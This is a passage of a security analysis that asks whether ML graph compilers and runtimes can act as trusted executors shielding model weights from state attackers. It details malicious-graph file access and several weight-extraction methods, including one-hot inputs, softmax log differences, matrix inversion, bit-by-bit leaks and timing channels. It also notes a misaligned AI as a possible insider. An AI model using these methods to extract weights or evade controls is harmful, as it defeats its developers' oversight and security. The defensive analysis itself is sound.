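# Machine-learning graph compilers and runtimes as trusted executors against state-level attackers

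## Why a graph executor would hold the weights, and who attacks it

Machine-learning compilers and runtimes are the programs that carry out a neural network's arithmetic on hardware. Google, Meta, Microsoft and others built them for speed, and most large AI models run through one. They might also serve as a security barrier. A company that wants to let researchers experiment on a secret model without giving them a chance to copy it could keep the model inside one of these programs and accept only a list of mathematical operations from the researchers. The program would then be the only barrier between the researchers' instructions and the model. Whether it could withstand a major state's intelligence service depends mostly on how many ordinary software flaws it has, who can reach them, and what an attacker gains from exploiting one.

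### One small graph

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic, and its weights are the numbers in it that are set by training. The weights are the part worth stealing because they condense the computing power, data and algorithmic work behind the model (RAND 2024). A thief who has them needs little more than the hardware to run them, which RAND, a research organisation, estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word).

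Software stores weights as tensors. A tensor is a block of numbers with a shape, so a 3×4 tensor is a table of three rows and four columns. A computation graph is a program that consists only of operations on tensors, with a record of which result feeds which operation. Here is one with three operations:

```
Z = MatMul(X, W)    X is 2×3 and W is 3×4, so Z is 2×4
S = Add(Z, b)       b holds 4 numbers, added to each row of Z
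P = Softmax(S)      each row becomes 4 positive numbers that sum to 1
```

The matrix multiplication computes each entry of Z as a sum of products, Z[i,j] = X[i,1]·W[1,j] + X[i,2]·W[2,j] + X[i,3]·W[3,j]. The softmax divides the exponential of each entry of S by the sum of the exponentials in its row. The example is a small version of a classifier's last step. X holds two inputs, W and b are the secret weights, and P holds the probabilities of four possible answers for each input.

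Each operation has an operator kernel (unrelated to the operating-system kernel), a native function, usually written in C++ or a GPU language, that does the computation. The MatMul kernel receives the memory addresses and shapes of X and W and loops over the entries. Before it runs, other code has to work out and check the shapes, which engineers call shape inference. If a researcher sends an X of shape 2×5 and no check rejects it, the kernel will try to read five rows of W, which has only three. That means reading 20 numbers from a tensor that holds 12, so the other eight come from the memory just after it. This is a memory-safety error, which C++ does not by itself prevent.

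Two kinds of software run graphs. A runtime loads the graph, allocates memory and calls a ready-made kernel for each operation, three calls in this case. A graph compiler translates the graph into new machine code, and may merge the addition and the softmax into a single loop to avoid writing S to main memory and reading it back. Many products do some of both.

### Research code outside, weights inside

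To study what happens inside a network, interpretability researchers need to read intermediate values such as Z and S, change a few of them, and see how P changes. They usually do this by writing Python code that loads the weights, and that code could also copy them.

RAND describes three ways for a company to let staff use weights without handing them over. It can offer a few reviewed functions, such as one that takes input vectors and returns the final layer's results, and another that takes gradients at the final layer and returns gradients at the inputs. It can let staff run any code in a closed environment whose output is too slow to copy the weights out. Or it can have them work in a secured room with an isolated network. RAND notes that popular debugging and interpretability software fits none of these because it gives full access to the weights.

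A graph executor falls between the reviewed functions and the arbitrary code. The researcher writes ordinary code on an ordinary machine. A tracing tool runs that code on stand-in tensors, which have the right shapes but no real values, and records the operations in a graph where W and b are only names. The graph then crosses the boundary to the executor, which loads it, attaches the real W and b, runs the operations and returns whichever outputs the company permits. The researcher's Python code and its packages never have access to the weights, which only the executor holds unencrypted.

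With this arrangement the company no longer has to trust the research code, but it has to trust the executor completely. The trusted code base (all the code that must be free of exploitable flaws for the weights to stay secret) includes the graph file parser, the shape inference, the optimiser, every operator kernel that a graph can call, and the libraries and drivers they depend on.

Four existing programs are the obvious candidates for the job.

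TensorFlow is a machine-learning framework that Google released as open source in 2015. It represents a model as a graph and runs it with a large library of operator kernels, most of them written in C++. The library has kernels for ordinary processors and for accelerators, the chips that do the heavy arithmetic. On the small graph, TensorFlow would look up one kernel for each of the three operations and call the kernels in order.

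XLA (Accelerated Linear Algebra) is a compiler that began inside TensorFlow and now also serves JAX, a newer Google framework. It rewrites the graph, merges operations where it can, and produces machine code for the tensor shapes in that graph.

PyTorch, the framework that Meta started and most AI researchers use, has a function called `torch.compile` that speeds up models. Its default compiler, TorchInductor, generates source code in C++ for CPUs and in Triton, a Python-like language, for GPUs, then passes that code to other compilers.

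Microsoft's ONNX Runtime runs models in ONNX, a file format for moving models between frameworks. It loads the file, optimises the graph, and assigns each part to an "execution provider", a back end for one kind of hardware. Its normal use is perhaps the closest to the one proposed here, since it already accepts graphs produced by other software.

### The attacker

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) give the fullest public definition of the attacker in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from March 2026. They plan for an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The operation also uses state infrastructure and access that the state has built up over decades.

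RAND defined five security levels in 2024. A system at Security Level 5 (SL5) could plausibly claim to thwart most top-priority operations by the most cyber-capable institutions, where "top-priority" means only the handful of operations that the most capable states put first. SL4 covers the standard operations of leading state groups, which the top cyber nations can carry out more than 100 times a year.

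An attacker of this kind would probably not need to break in to submit a graph. RAND's experts gave a top-priority state operation a better than 80 percent chance of successfully bribing staff at an average technology company with only basic security, and the same chance of placing its own candidate in a job there. A company that aims for SL5 would vet its people much harder, but Thiergart and colleagues list it as an open question whether private vetting can suffice at all. An attacker could also take over an honest researcher's workstation and send graphs in that person's name. The graph's author may also be an AI model, since the draft's primary use case is a laboratory close to automating its own research. The draft counts a misaligned model as a form of insider threat. The executor's designers therefore have to assume that some graphs come from an attacker who has chosen every byte.

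They also have to assume that this enemy knows of flaws they do not, called zero-days. RAND reports market prices between $10,000 and $2.5 million for one, so $1 billion would buy 400 even at the top price. It also cites a median of five years between an exploit developer finding a zero-day and an outsider finding it. An executor with every published flaw fixed could therefore still have several that a state has known about for years. According to RAND, monitoring software and a modest number of defensive layers can stop an attacker with two zero-days but may well fail against one with 50.

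All four candidates are open source and widely used, which helps the attacker. A state team can install the same version, feed it malformed graphs for months and perfect an exploit before it submits anything. It can also reuse what it finds against other targets, which is why, according to RAND, well-funded groups invest heavily in flaws in common software. RAND's figures on zero-days date from 2024 or earlier and may now be too low. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI helps attackers find vulnerabilities, although it can also help defenders audit code.

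### What the rules ask of code that touches weights

RAND's levels are cumulative, so a system at SL5 must also meet the requirements of every lower level. The first rule that applies to an executor appears at SL3, the level for defending against criminal syndicates and insiders. Any code with access to the weights must minimise its attack surface, meaning the parts that an outsider's input can reach. It must also offer only simple forms of access and use as little external code as possible, all of it highly trusted and well established. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd as saying that "the attack surface is the vulnerability" against a persistent attacker.

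This rule counts both for and against the four candidates. They are well established after years of heavy use, but their developers set out to support as many models and chips as possible, which makes it harder to keep the attack surface small.

At SL4, RAND asks for confidential computing, in which the hardware isolates a protected region, called an enclave, from the rest of the machine. The enclave may run only prespecified, audited and signed code, which decrypts the weights, runs the model, and outputs only the model's response.

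A graph executor complies with this rule only if a graph counts as data, like a prompt to a chatbot, and not as code. A company could audit and sign the executor once, but it could not prespecify the graphs, because the arrangement is meant to let researchers write new ones all the time. Even if graphs are generously counted as data, an executor that returns Z and S gives out more than the model's response, so some departure from the letter of SL4 seems unavoidable for this kind of research.

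The SL5 draft is more permissive about research but stricter about code. It keeps the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated subnetworks with minimal software, and allows interpretability work inside them. It requires all code to be tested and signed before it enters, and forbids interactive coding inside. That is a heavy burden for a researcher who tries twenty variants of an experiment in an afternoon, which helps explain why signing one executor and then sending it graphs looks attractive.

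But the draft's signature rule covers all code that runs on an accelerator in the enclave, including the binaries for single operations. A runtime with a fixed set of kernels can in principle meet this rule, because the company can review and sign each kernel in advance. XLA and TorchInductor produce new machine code for each new graph, and no human has reviewed that code. The company could let the compiler sign its own output, but that signature would prove only where the code came from, not that it is safe.

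Thiergart and colleagues also want protection against composition attacks, in which a compromised host computer combines authorised operations into a sequence that carries data out. A graph executor is exposed to this attack because a graph is itself a sequence of authorised operations, chosen by the person under suspicion. The draft mentions two possible remedies. Firmware could enforce an approved order of tasks, or the company could restrict work to large fused kernels that somebody has verified not to leak, alone or in combination. Either would remove much of the freedom that makes graphs useful to researchers, and the draft leaves open whether such mechanisms are feasible for interpretability.

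### RAND's verdict on the popular platforms

RAND was brief and pessimistic about the candidates themselves. Its SL4 benchmark allows only applications from an approved list onto devices with sensitive access, and RAND adds that popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict review "because of their many dependencies". Dependencies are the other packages a program needs to work, each with its own authors and flaws. RAND thinks that securing the platforms, or building an in-house alternative, would take a very significant effort. Elsewhere in the same report, it names TensorFlow, PyTorch and CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming GPUs, as unlikely to be secure because of sprawling dependencies or too much flexibility, and cites TensorFlow's own security guidance.

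RAND's opinion is informed and should carry some weight, but it is not an audit. It draws on interviews with 32 experts and includes no dependency count or test results. Those experts disagreed sharply about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The verdict also concerns whole platforms as normally installed. A company that wanted only an executor could leave out the training code, the data loaders and most of the Python. Removing code would do less to answer the complaint about flexibility, because researchers would want the executor to accept a wide range of graphs.

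Later documents from the same circle neither reverse nor test the verdict. The SL5 draft names no machine-learning framework, but it does call for minimal software around the weights, and it says organisations should develop or reimplement critical components themselves where the supply-chain risk is unacceptable. The contributors listed in its acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO) and Anthropic's deputy CISO, though the draft says this does not necessarily imply endorsement. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the project page of the group behind the draft, says that current best practice at frontier AI companies does not reach SL5.

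Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere to rank priorities for AI security by importance. Confidential computing came fourth, a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth, and formal verification (mathematical proof that a system has a given property) ninth. Hardening machine-learning frameworks is not in the top ten, which looks like a gap. Confidential computing shields the executor from the machine around it, but does not stop a hostile graph submitted through the executor's normal input.

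### Four tests for an executor

RAND's verdict gives a reason to look closely at each candidate, and four tests would show whether it holds.

One is the amount of code that a graph can reach, from the file parser down to the accelerator's driver. RAND's SL4 benchmark offers a rough standard, which is that what remains exposed should be small enough for people to harden, review and attack-test comprehensively, often by hand. The amount of reachable code matters more than the size of the whole product, although the two are hard to separate in software that loads components on demand.

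Resistance to hostile input has to be judged separately from program size, since a large program can be more carefully written than a small one. The evidence comes from advisories (published notices of security flaws) and from fuzzing, in which testers run code on many generated inputs to find those that crash it. Both need careful interpretation. For example, a long list of advisories may result from bad code or diligent searching, and a short one may mean only that few people have looked.

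The maintainers of a software project decide which attacks it will defend against. If they regard untrusted graphs as the user's own risk, as TensorFlow's maintainers largely do in their security policy, they may handle a crash from a malformed graph as an ordinary bug, without urgency or a security advisory. A company that still uses the program as an executor has to find, rank and fix those flaws itself, while facing an attacker with $1 billion.

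The last test is how much an attacker gains from one flaw. A flaw in the executor can give the attacker control of the process that holds the weights, whereas a flaw in a file parser in a well-divided system gives control of a process that holds nothing valuable. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for scrambling the layout of weights in accelerator memory, describes how PyTorch and vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, keep weights permanently in memory in large contiguous regions and read them in a predictable order. It addresses attackers with access to the hardware, but the same layout would probably also help an attacker who can use a memory-safety error to read any address, because a few correct guesses about where the weights begin would expose all of them. The attacker would still have to get terabytes out through the executor's permitted outputs, and how long that takes depends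 on whatever rate limit the company has set.

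## What a graph can do without exploiting any bug

Some of a graph's powers come from the executor's design, so fixing bugs does not remove them. An executor restricted to the small graph's three operations can only do arithmetic. TensorFlow's operations go well beyond arithmetic because a TensorFlow graph often has to do a whole job, from loading training images to writing results to disk. Anyone allowed to submit a TensorFlow graph can do these things too.

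### Files, loops and outside code

*Machine Learning Models are Code* (2023), by the AI security company HiddenLayer, presents example graphs that take only a few lines each. HiddenLayer saved the graphs in SavedModel, TensorFlow's standard file format, and ran them with TensorFlow's own command-line tool. One graph ignored its input, read a file named secret.txt and returned the file's text as output. Another decoded a string and wrote it to a new file. A longer example searches the disk for web pages and overwrites each with code that lets an attacker control the server.

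These operations run with the permissions of the TensorFlow process. In an executor, that process holds the decrypted weights, so an attacker could use a hostile graph to search for decryption keys, configuration files or other researchers' results.

The web-page example also needs control flow, meaning operations that repeat part of a graph or choose between two parts depending on a computed value. TensorFlow, XLA and ONNX all have such operations, and legitimate models use them (a language model may generate tokens in a loop until it produces a stop token). But a graph with loops can run for an unpredictable time, and one with branches can work normally until it receives a particular input. HiddenLayer built an image-recognition model of this second kind, which leaked data only when given specific image files.

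Calling back into Python is harder. TensorFlow's `py_function` operation does this, but HiddenLayer found that it does not persist in a SavedModel and works only inside the Python program that created it. A saved TensorFlow graph therefore does not normally contain Python code.

PyTorch's format for exported graphs, .pt2, may separate the two less cleanly. *pytorch PyTorch 2.10.0 Release deserialize* (ez-lbz, 2026), a submission to a vulnerability database, describes how the loader can fall back to pickle, Python's general format for saving objects. Running code during loading is part of how pickle works (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026, *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*). The claim about .pt2 comes from one person, who also proposed a fix, so a company should test it on the version it plans to use. If the claim is correct, the attacker's code runs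 before the executor reads any of the graph's operations.

XLA and ONNX are closer to pure arithmetic. Neither has a standard operation that opens a file by name, although an ONNX file can refer to weights kept in separate files. But both let developers add their own operations. *XLA Custom Calls*, in OpenXLA's official documentation, describes how a graph can name an external operation, which native code registered with XLA then carries out. ONNX Runtime similarly lets the host program register a native library of custom operators before it opens the model.

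In both cases the graph contains only a name, and the native code must already be on the machine. A company could therefore list every registered function and delete the ones it does not need. It should not rely on the graph's description of them. In r-xla's interface for the R programming language, for example, the graph's author sets the flag for whether a custom call's function has side effects.

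### Malicious models made of ordinary parts

HiddenLayer used operations with obvious names such as `read_file`, which a scanner can easily look for. In *My model is malware to you*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) investigated what an attacker could do with less obvious ones. They first identified which TensorFlow functions are "persistent", meaning they remain in the saved model after the Python program that built it is gone. They then used large language models to classify what each one can do.

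The TensorAbuse paper identified 1,083 persistent functions in TensorFlow 2.15.0, with five main capabilities that include file access and network messaging. Twenty of these functions were enough to build four attacks. One leaks a file, one exposes the machine's IP address, one runs arbitrary code, and one gives the attacker a command line. None of the scanners tested, including those of the model-sharing sites Hugging Face and TensorFlow Hub, detected any of the attacks.

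Nabeel and Starov (2025), in *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, did a similar search on TensorFlow 2.18.0. They gave an AI agent the source code, the documentation and a web search tool, and had it look for persistent functions that could read or write files, or send or receive data. They checked its findings by hand. An operation for printing tensors could append to a file, one for debugging could send a tensor to another computer, and one for loading fixed-length training records could read an arbitrary file.

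Their two worked attacks are less convincing than their list of operations, because both attacks pass data through `py_function`. If HiddenLayer is right that `py_function` does not survive saving, that step would probably fail on a victim's machine. The listed operations do not depend on it.

The TensorAbuse attacks have better support because two other groups have run them. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, ran all four, traced their system calls (a program's requests to the operating system), and detected every attack with their tool, ModelShield. Digregorio and colleagues also detected all four, using a tool that compares a model's system calls with those expected at each stage of its use. They stress that such an attack can begin when the model runs, so inspecting only the loading stage will miss it.

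Ali and Case also explain why scanners that look for suspicious operations are bad at detecting these attacks. ModelScan flagged two of the four attacks because they contained operations for calling remote machines, and ModelAudit flagged all four because they contained operations for saving and restoring weights. But both scanners gave identical warnings about harmless models with the same operations, so Ali and Case counted none of the warnings as detections. Whether an operation is dangerous often depends on its arguments, such as which file it opens.

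Real attackers do not seem to have taken up the method yet. Ali and Case scanned 145,000 public models uploaded in spring 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, all in pickle or other Python-related formats and none in TensorFlow's. This is weak evidence, since TensorFlow and Keras models made up only 0.8 percent of those they scanned. Pickle is also much easier to abuse, so most criminals have no reason to use anything else. A state attacker would have a reason to use another format if the executor refused pickle.

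### What the projects promise

TensorFlow's maintainers warn in their current security policy, under the heading "TensorFlow models are programs", that "using untrusted models or graphs is equivalent to running untrusted code". They recommend running such graphs in a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach, and add that there are currently no good ways to detect malicious graphs.

The policy also states that TensorFlow's built-in server, `tf.train.Server`, accepts connections from anywhere and executes the graphs it receives without any checks. Anyone who can reach it over the network can therefore run code with the privileges of the user who started it. The maintainers intend it for internal communication only. A company that put this server between researchers and weights would not be protecting the weights.

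TensorFlow's maintainers also leave isolation between users to whoever runs the service, and do not treat security problems that result from missing isolation as vulnerabilities in TensorFlow. Even memory corruption counts as a vulnerability only if an attacker can reach and exploit it through production-grade, benign models. When HiddenLayer reported its file-reading and file-writing graphs to Google in 2023, Google replied that the issue was not severe enough to track as a security bug, and recommended a sandbox. That is a reasonable position for software whose users mostly run models they trust, but building a graph executor on TensorFlow would mean using it in a way its maintainers discourage.

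PyTorch's *Security Policy*, as shipped with version 2.6.0, is almost the same. It describes models as programs, recommends running untrusted ones in a sandbox, and warns that PyTorch's distributed computing features run any work they receive without checking it. It does not count any of these risks as vulnerabilities.

PyTorch's maintainers also tell users not to feed sensitive data to an untrusted model, even in a sandbox. A sandbox controls which files and networks a program can reach, but not what the program does with the data its user gives it. A graph executor goes against this advice because it runs a graph that somebody else wrote on the company's most sensitive data.

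The ONNX project's security assurance case (ONNX, 2026) sets out which attacks its software should withstand. The project aims for memory safety when its package parses a hostile file or works out the tensor shapes in it, but running an untrusted model in the project's reference implementation is out of scope. Loading a model does not run the project's checker, so a company would have to call it separately. The company could not rely on the checker fully, since a model that passes may still contain operations that break the ONNX specification.

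All of that concerns the ONNX format and its own package, not Microsoft's ONNX Runtime, which is a separate program. ONNX's security policy makes whoever runs a model responsible for isolation, resource limits and other safeguards. Microsoft does not appear to have published a policy on untrusted graphs for ONNX Runtime, nor does OpenXLA appear to have published one for XLA.

According to TensorFlow's policy, compiling a model with XLA "should be safe" if the user goes through the recommended entry points. This is the most encouraging statement about any of the four candidates, but it covers only compilation and does not address what the compiled program may do when it runs. XLA also relies on LLVM, a widely used set of compiler components, and LLVM's maintainers explicitly do not consider many of their tools hardened against malicious input.

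### What an operator allowlist removes

The obvious response is for the executor to accept only graphs whose operations are all on a fixed list, called an operator allowlist. For the small graph, the list would have three entries, MatMul, Add and Softmax. An executor for research on language models would need more, but far fewer than TensorFlow's 1,083 persistent functions.

Ali and Case consider it impractical to block legitimate framework functions, because harmless models depend on them. That is true of a public site such as Hugging Face, which has to take models from everyone. A company with its own executor can block these functions much more easily. It supplies the weights itself, so no graph needs to open a file of saved weights, and it can pass input data in as tensors, so no graph needs to read a data set or contact a server.

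An allowlist for a graph executor would probably also reject some harmless models. PickleBall, a tool that derives allowlists of Python functions for pickle files, blocked all 84 malicious models in a test set that Ali and Case used, but it also rejected 51 of the 252 harmless ones. Researchers whose models were rejected would probably ask for additions to the list. The company would then have to review what each new operation can do with every possible argument, because an operation can do things its name doesn't suggest, as the printing and debugging operations do. The check also has to cover the smaller graphs inside loops, branches and functions, where an attacker could otherwise hide a forbidden operation.

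A strict allowlist is worth the effort because, if the permitted kernels contain no flaws, it prevents a graph from opening files, using the network, calling Python or invoking native code from outside the list. The graph can then only do arithmetic on the tensors that the executor gives it, which include the weights.

### Reading the weights through the outputs

Every graph comes with a list of the tensors it should return. In the small graph that list contains only P. A hostile researcher can add one name:

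```
outputs: P, W
```

An executor that follows this instruction returns all 12 numbers in W. It makes no error, and every operation in the graph is on the allowlist.

The company could forbid weight tensors as outputs. The researcher would then add zero to W and return the sum, which is technically a new tensor. A stricter executor might trace such copies through the graph and refuse them too. But the original three operations will do, with a suitable choice of X:

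```
X = 1 0 0        Z = MatMul(X, W) = row 1 of W
    0 1 0                           row 2 of W
```

Each row of X picks out one row of W. A second run with the row 0 0 1 gives the third row. An honest researcher would send exactly the same graph and would often ask for Z too.

Suppose the company gives up on intermediate values and returns only P. The softmax makes the theft slightly more laborious. Taking the logarithm of a probability gives the matching entry of S minus a constant, and the constant is the same across the row. If the attacker sends a row of zeros, the product with W is zero and only b is left:

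```
row of zeros:              log P[j] = b[j] - c0
row with 1 in position i:  log P[j] = W[i,j] + b[j] - ci
difference:                W[i,j] + (c0 - ci)
```

The attacker now has every row of W, with an unknown constant added to all four numbers in the row. The constant doesn't affect the probabilities, because adding the same amount to every entry in a row of S leaves the softmax unchanged. The stolen W, with the logarithms from the row of zeros in place of b, gives the same probabilities as the original for every input, apart from rounding. The attack takes four input rows, or two runs of the small graph.

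A large model has many layers with nonlinear steps between them, and an ordinary chatbot user sees only the model's input and output. But someone who writes the graph can feed any matrix directly into the multiplication at any layer and return the result, so every weight matrix in the model is as exposed as W.

A reviewer might notice inputs made of ones and zeros, but ordinary inputs also work. If X has three rows and none of them is a combination of the other two, then X has an inverse and W = X⁻¹Z. By the same algebra, if a layer has 10,000 inputs, someone who records what enters and leaves it for 10,000 sufficiently varied tokens can solve for its weight matrix, though less accurately if the recorded values are heavily rounded. Interpretability researchers routinely record such values. An honest researcher could unintentionally collect enough data to reconstruct part of the model, and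 an attacker would only have to steal the data set.

The detectors that caught the TensorAbuse attacks would not catch a graph that returns W. Ali and Case, and separately Digregorio and colleagues, look for harmful effects on the host machine, such as opening a sensitive file and then a network connection. A graph that returns W needs only system calls that an honest graph would also make.

### Why the executor needs an output rule

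The executor therefore needs a rule about which outputs may leave it, separate from the rule about which operations may run. Forbidding every output that depends on the weights would be too strict, because it would block Z, S and P in the small graph and, in general, everything a researcher might want to know about the model.

Allowing only small outputs is more promising, but it slows the theft without preventing it. If an executor returns a single yes or no per run, a graph can test whether W[1,1] is greater than zero, and each later run can compare it with a value halfway through the remaining range. A weight stored in 16 bits has at most 65,536 possible values, so 16 answers identify it. HiddenLayer suggested a similar method for files, in which a model that returns only a predicted class leaks the contents piece by piece.

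At that rate the 16 numbers in W and b take 256 runs, which is easily feasible. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights would take 16 trillion runs. The attacker can encode the information differently and compress it somewhat, but still has to get it out of the executor. A limit on the total number of bits that leave the executor therefore works against every variant above, whether the attacker returns W openly, uses a matrix of ones and zeros, or solves equations from ordinary data. The company would have to apply the limit to all runs and all researchers combined, since a state could control several accounts. How low to set the limit is a separate problem, and a limit that protects the model as a whole may still let out a small but valuable part of it.

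The limit also has to cover timing and error messages, not just tensors. A graph with a loop can repeat a calculation more times when W[1,1] is large, so anyone who can time the run learns something about the weight. An attacker can also write a graph that fails if a weight exceeds some threshold, so that an error reveals that it does. The executor could return results at fixed times and give the same uninformative message for every failure, but researchers would then find it harder to debug their graphs.

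Correct code is still just as important. If the part of the executor that counts outgoing bits runs in the same process as the operator kernels, an attacker who exploits a memory-safety error in one kernel may be able to change the count or skip the check.

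## How much code runs when a graph runs

A student could write the small graph's three operations in about fifty lines of C. The four candidates use far more code for the same job, and any of that code that runs in the same process as the weights is part of the trusted code base.

### From the file to the chip

On a machine with an Nvidia GPU, the small graph goes through up to nine stages.

| Stage | What happens to the small graph | Code involved |
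|---|---|---|
| Parser | The file's bytes become three operations with named inputs | Protocol Buffers, a Google data format, for TensorFlow and ONNX; a zip and JSON reader for PyTorch's .pt2 |
| Shape inference | Z, S and P each get the shape 2×4 | Rules for each operation |
| Optimisation | The addition and the softmax may merge | Rewriting passes in the runtime or compiler |
| Code generator | The merged loop becomes low-level code | XLA with LLVM; TorchInductor with Triton, which also uses LLVM |
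| Assembler | The low-level code becomes GPU instructions | Nvidia's assembler |
| Memory allocator | Z, S and P get addresses in memory | The framework's allocator, on top of the driver's |
| Operator kernels | The addition and the softmax run | Ready-made functions, or the newly generated loop |
| Vendor libraries | The matrix multiplication runs | Often Nvidia's cuBLAS |
| Driver and firmware | The GPU receives each kernel and starts it | Nvidia's driver, the operating-system kernel, the GPU's firmware |

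According to OpenXLA's documentation, TensorFlow in its ordinary mode skips the code generator and the assembler because its GPU kernels are precompiled. ONNX Runtime normally skips them too.

XLA accepts graphs in a format called StableHLO. OpenXLA's *StableHLO Specification* includes an example much like the small graph, with six operations and an image, weights and a bias as inputs. StableHLO has no softmax operation, so the tool that produces the graph has to build it from simpler ones such as an exponential, a sum and a division. XLA then relies on LLVM for much of the remaining work. According to *Glow* (2018), a paper on a competing compiler, XLA itself generated LLVM's intermediate code for operations such as matrix multiplication and relied on LLVM to speed up the others.

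*Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* (2026) reports that TorchInductor converts the graph to ATen, PyTorch's library of tensor operations, and then to Triton and C++. With either XLA or TorchInductor, the trusted code base therefore includes at least two compilers.

Nobody outside Nvidia can fully review the last few stages, though a company could perhaps negotiate access to the source code. Zhang and Ali-Eldin (2025), in *The Hidden Bloat in Machine Learning Systems*, note that cuBLAS and cuDNN (Nvidia's library for neural networks) are proprietary, and that Nvidia has published no specification for how a library file stores its GPU code. Three of the four largest shared libraries (files of machine code that several programs can load) in their PyTorch installation came from Nvidia.

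### Counting the lines

The published counts use different methods, so they allow only rough comparisons.

| Program | Version or date | What the count covers | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 2.21.0 | C and C++, without tests, third-party code or XLA | 1.79 million |
| XLA and neighbouring compiler code | Early 2023 | TensorFlow's compiler folder | Over 0.8 million |
| PyTorch | 2.12.0 | C and C++, without tests or third-party code | 0.83 million |
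| PyTorch | 2.6.0 | C and C++ in Debian's whole package | 0.98 million |
| ONNX Runtime | 1.23.2 | C and C++ in Debian's whole package | 3.34 million |
| ONNX Runtime | January 2022 | Main code in all languages | 0.47 million |
| LLVM toolchain | 21.1.8 | C and C++ in Debian's whole package | 9.05 million |
| llama.cpp | March 2026 | C and C++ in Debian's whole package | 0.41 million |

The TensorFlow figure and the first PyTorch figure come from OpenNN's *Source lines of code*, which used cloc, a tool that ignores blank lines and comments. OpenNN is a rival library with only 34,926 lines of C and C++, and its developers have an interest in making the others look big. The Linux distribution Debian has no such interest, and it lists a similar total for PyTorch 2.6.0. Debian also counts 1.28 million lines of Python in that package. Most of TorchInductor is Python, where memory-safety errors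 are rare, but the C++ and Triton code it generates can still contain them.

The XLA figure is indirect because it also covers other compiler code. *NeuRI* (2023), a paper on fuzzing machine-learning compilers, gives more than 800,000 lines for TensorFlow's compiler folder, which contained XLA at the time. XLA is now in TensorFlow's folder for third-party code, which OpenNN left out. A TensorFlow executor that also uses XLA therefore probably has more than two million lines of C and C++, not counting LLVM.

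For ONNX Runtime, the two counts differ by a factor of seven. Debian's figure covers every C and C++ file in the package, including tests. Sokrates' *microsoft / onnxruntime* (2022), a report from a code-analysis tool, counts only the main code that the project's own developers maintain. Of its 474,615 lines, 328,160 are in the central `onnxruntime` folder. The program also grew in the nearly four years between the two versions. For an audit, a company would need to count the lines in the files that go into its own build, and I expect the result to be well below Debian's figure.

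LLVM's total size also overstates how much of it XLA needs. Debian's LLVM package has 7.6 million lines of C++, slightly more than the 7.4 million in its package for the Firefox browser, but the LLVM package also includes compilers for C, C++ and Fortran, a linker and a C library. XLA needs only the optimiser and the code generators for the chips in use.

llama.cpp is a useful comparison because it does little except run language models. Even so, Debian lists 353,828 lines of C++ and 51,268 of C for it.

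### Counting the operators

TensorFlow defines more than 1,500 operators, according to *NeuRI*, and XLA supports about 450 of them. A company that ran only what XLA can compile would lose about 70 percent of TensorFlow's operators. (The 1,083 persistent functions that Zhu and colleagues found belong to TensorFlow's Python interface, so that number is not a count of operators.) PyTorch has roughly 2,000 operators if variants of the same operation count separately. The ONNX standard has roughly 200, and ONNX Runtime adds some of Microsoft's own.

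A program with a short operator list can still be large, because one operator may have separate kernels for 32-bit and 16-bit numbers, for CPUs and GPUs, and for several generations of GPU. XLA has similar duplication at a higher level. *Composable and Modular Code Generation in MLIR* (2022) points out that XLA's compilers for GPUs and for Google's TPU chips share little code. This separation helps a company with only one kind of chip, because it can leave out the other compiler.

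### What ships and what a graph can reach

A line of code is reachable if some graph and input make the executor run it. The reachable code is smaller than the code that ships but larger than the code that honest researchers use, and it is hard to measure directly.

Zhang and Ali-Eldin measured how much code ordinary work uses. They ran a model and recorded which CPU functions it called and which GPU kernels the Nvidia driver looked up by name. They then erased the unused code from the libraries and ran the model again to check that the results were essentially the same.

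When PyTorch classified images with a small model, it loaded 111 shared libraries containing 616,000 CPU functions and used about 43,000 of them, leaving 93 percent unused. For the same model, TensorFlow loaded 251 libraries containing 984,000 functions and used about 344,000, leaving 65 percent unused. Zhang and Ali-Eldin suspect that many of TensorFlow's calls do nothing useful. The unused share was similar for a much larger model. When a PyTorch-based program ran Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters, 92 percent of its functions went unused.

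These numbers are a lower bound on what an attacker can reach, because an attacker will choose unusual operations, data types and shapes. Zhang and Ali-Eldin also compared pairs of jobs. For each pair, they took the functions in PyTorch's main GPU library that either job used, and worked out what share both used. The share was 73 to 96 percent for CPU functions but only 6 to 42 percent for GPU kernels. Different graphs seem to run much the same CPU code but different kernels, so the extra code an attacker can reach is probably mostly kernels. An allowlist would therefore cut the number of reachable kernels much more than the amount of shared CPU code that runs before them.

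Fuzzing gives a second lower bound, probably a better one for this purpose. The tester compiles the program with extra instructions that record each branch taken (each outcome of an "if" or a loop test), then runs thousands of generated graphs. The 2026 fuzzing paper did this for PyTorch 2.13.0 and ONNX Runtime 1.27.0. In ONNX Runtime it measured the core folder, which holds the graph optimiser and the code that assigns operations to back ends and kernels. In PyTorch it measured three main folders but left out the kernel files, as *NeuRI* had done. Leaving out kernels makes sense for testing compilers, but a company that wants to know what code a hostile graph can reach would have to include them.

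An upper bound on the code a graph can run has to come from static analysis that follows every possible call. The bound is loose for machine-learning frameworks because they look up kernels in a table at run time, so an analysis tool may have to assume that a graph can reach every kernel in the table. The simplest way to tighten the bound is to remove entries from the table.

Unreachable code can make a security report look alarming. Zhang, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable*, studied 15 containers, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. Files that the test jobs never opened accounted for 66 to 99 percent of the known vulnerabilities. Most of the vulnerabilities were in general-purpose packages, not the machine-learning software. Deleting unused files takes little effort and is worth doing, but it doesn't remove unknown flaws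 in the parser or the kernels, which a hostile graph is much more likely to reach.

### Systems built to be small

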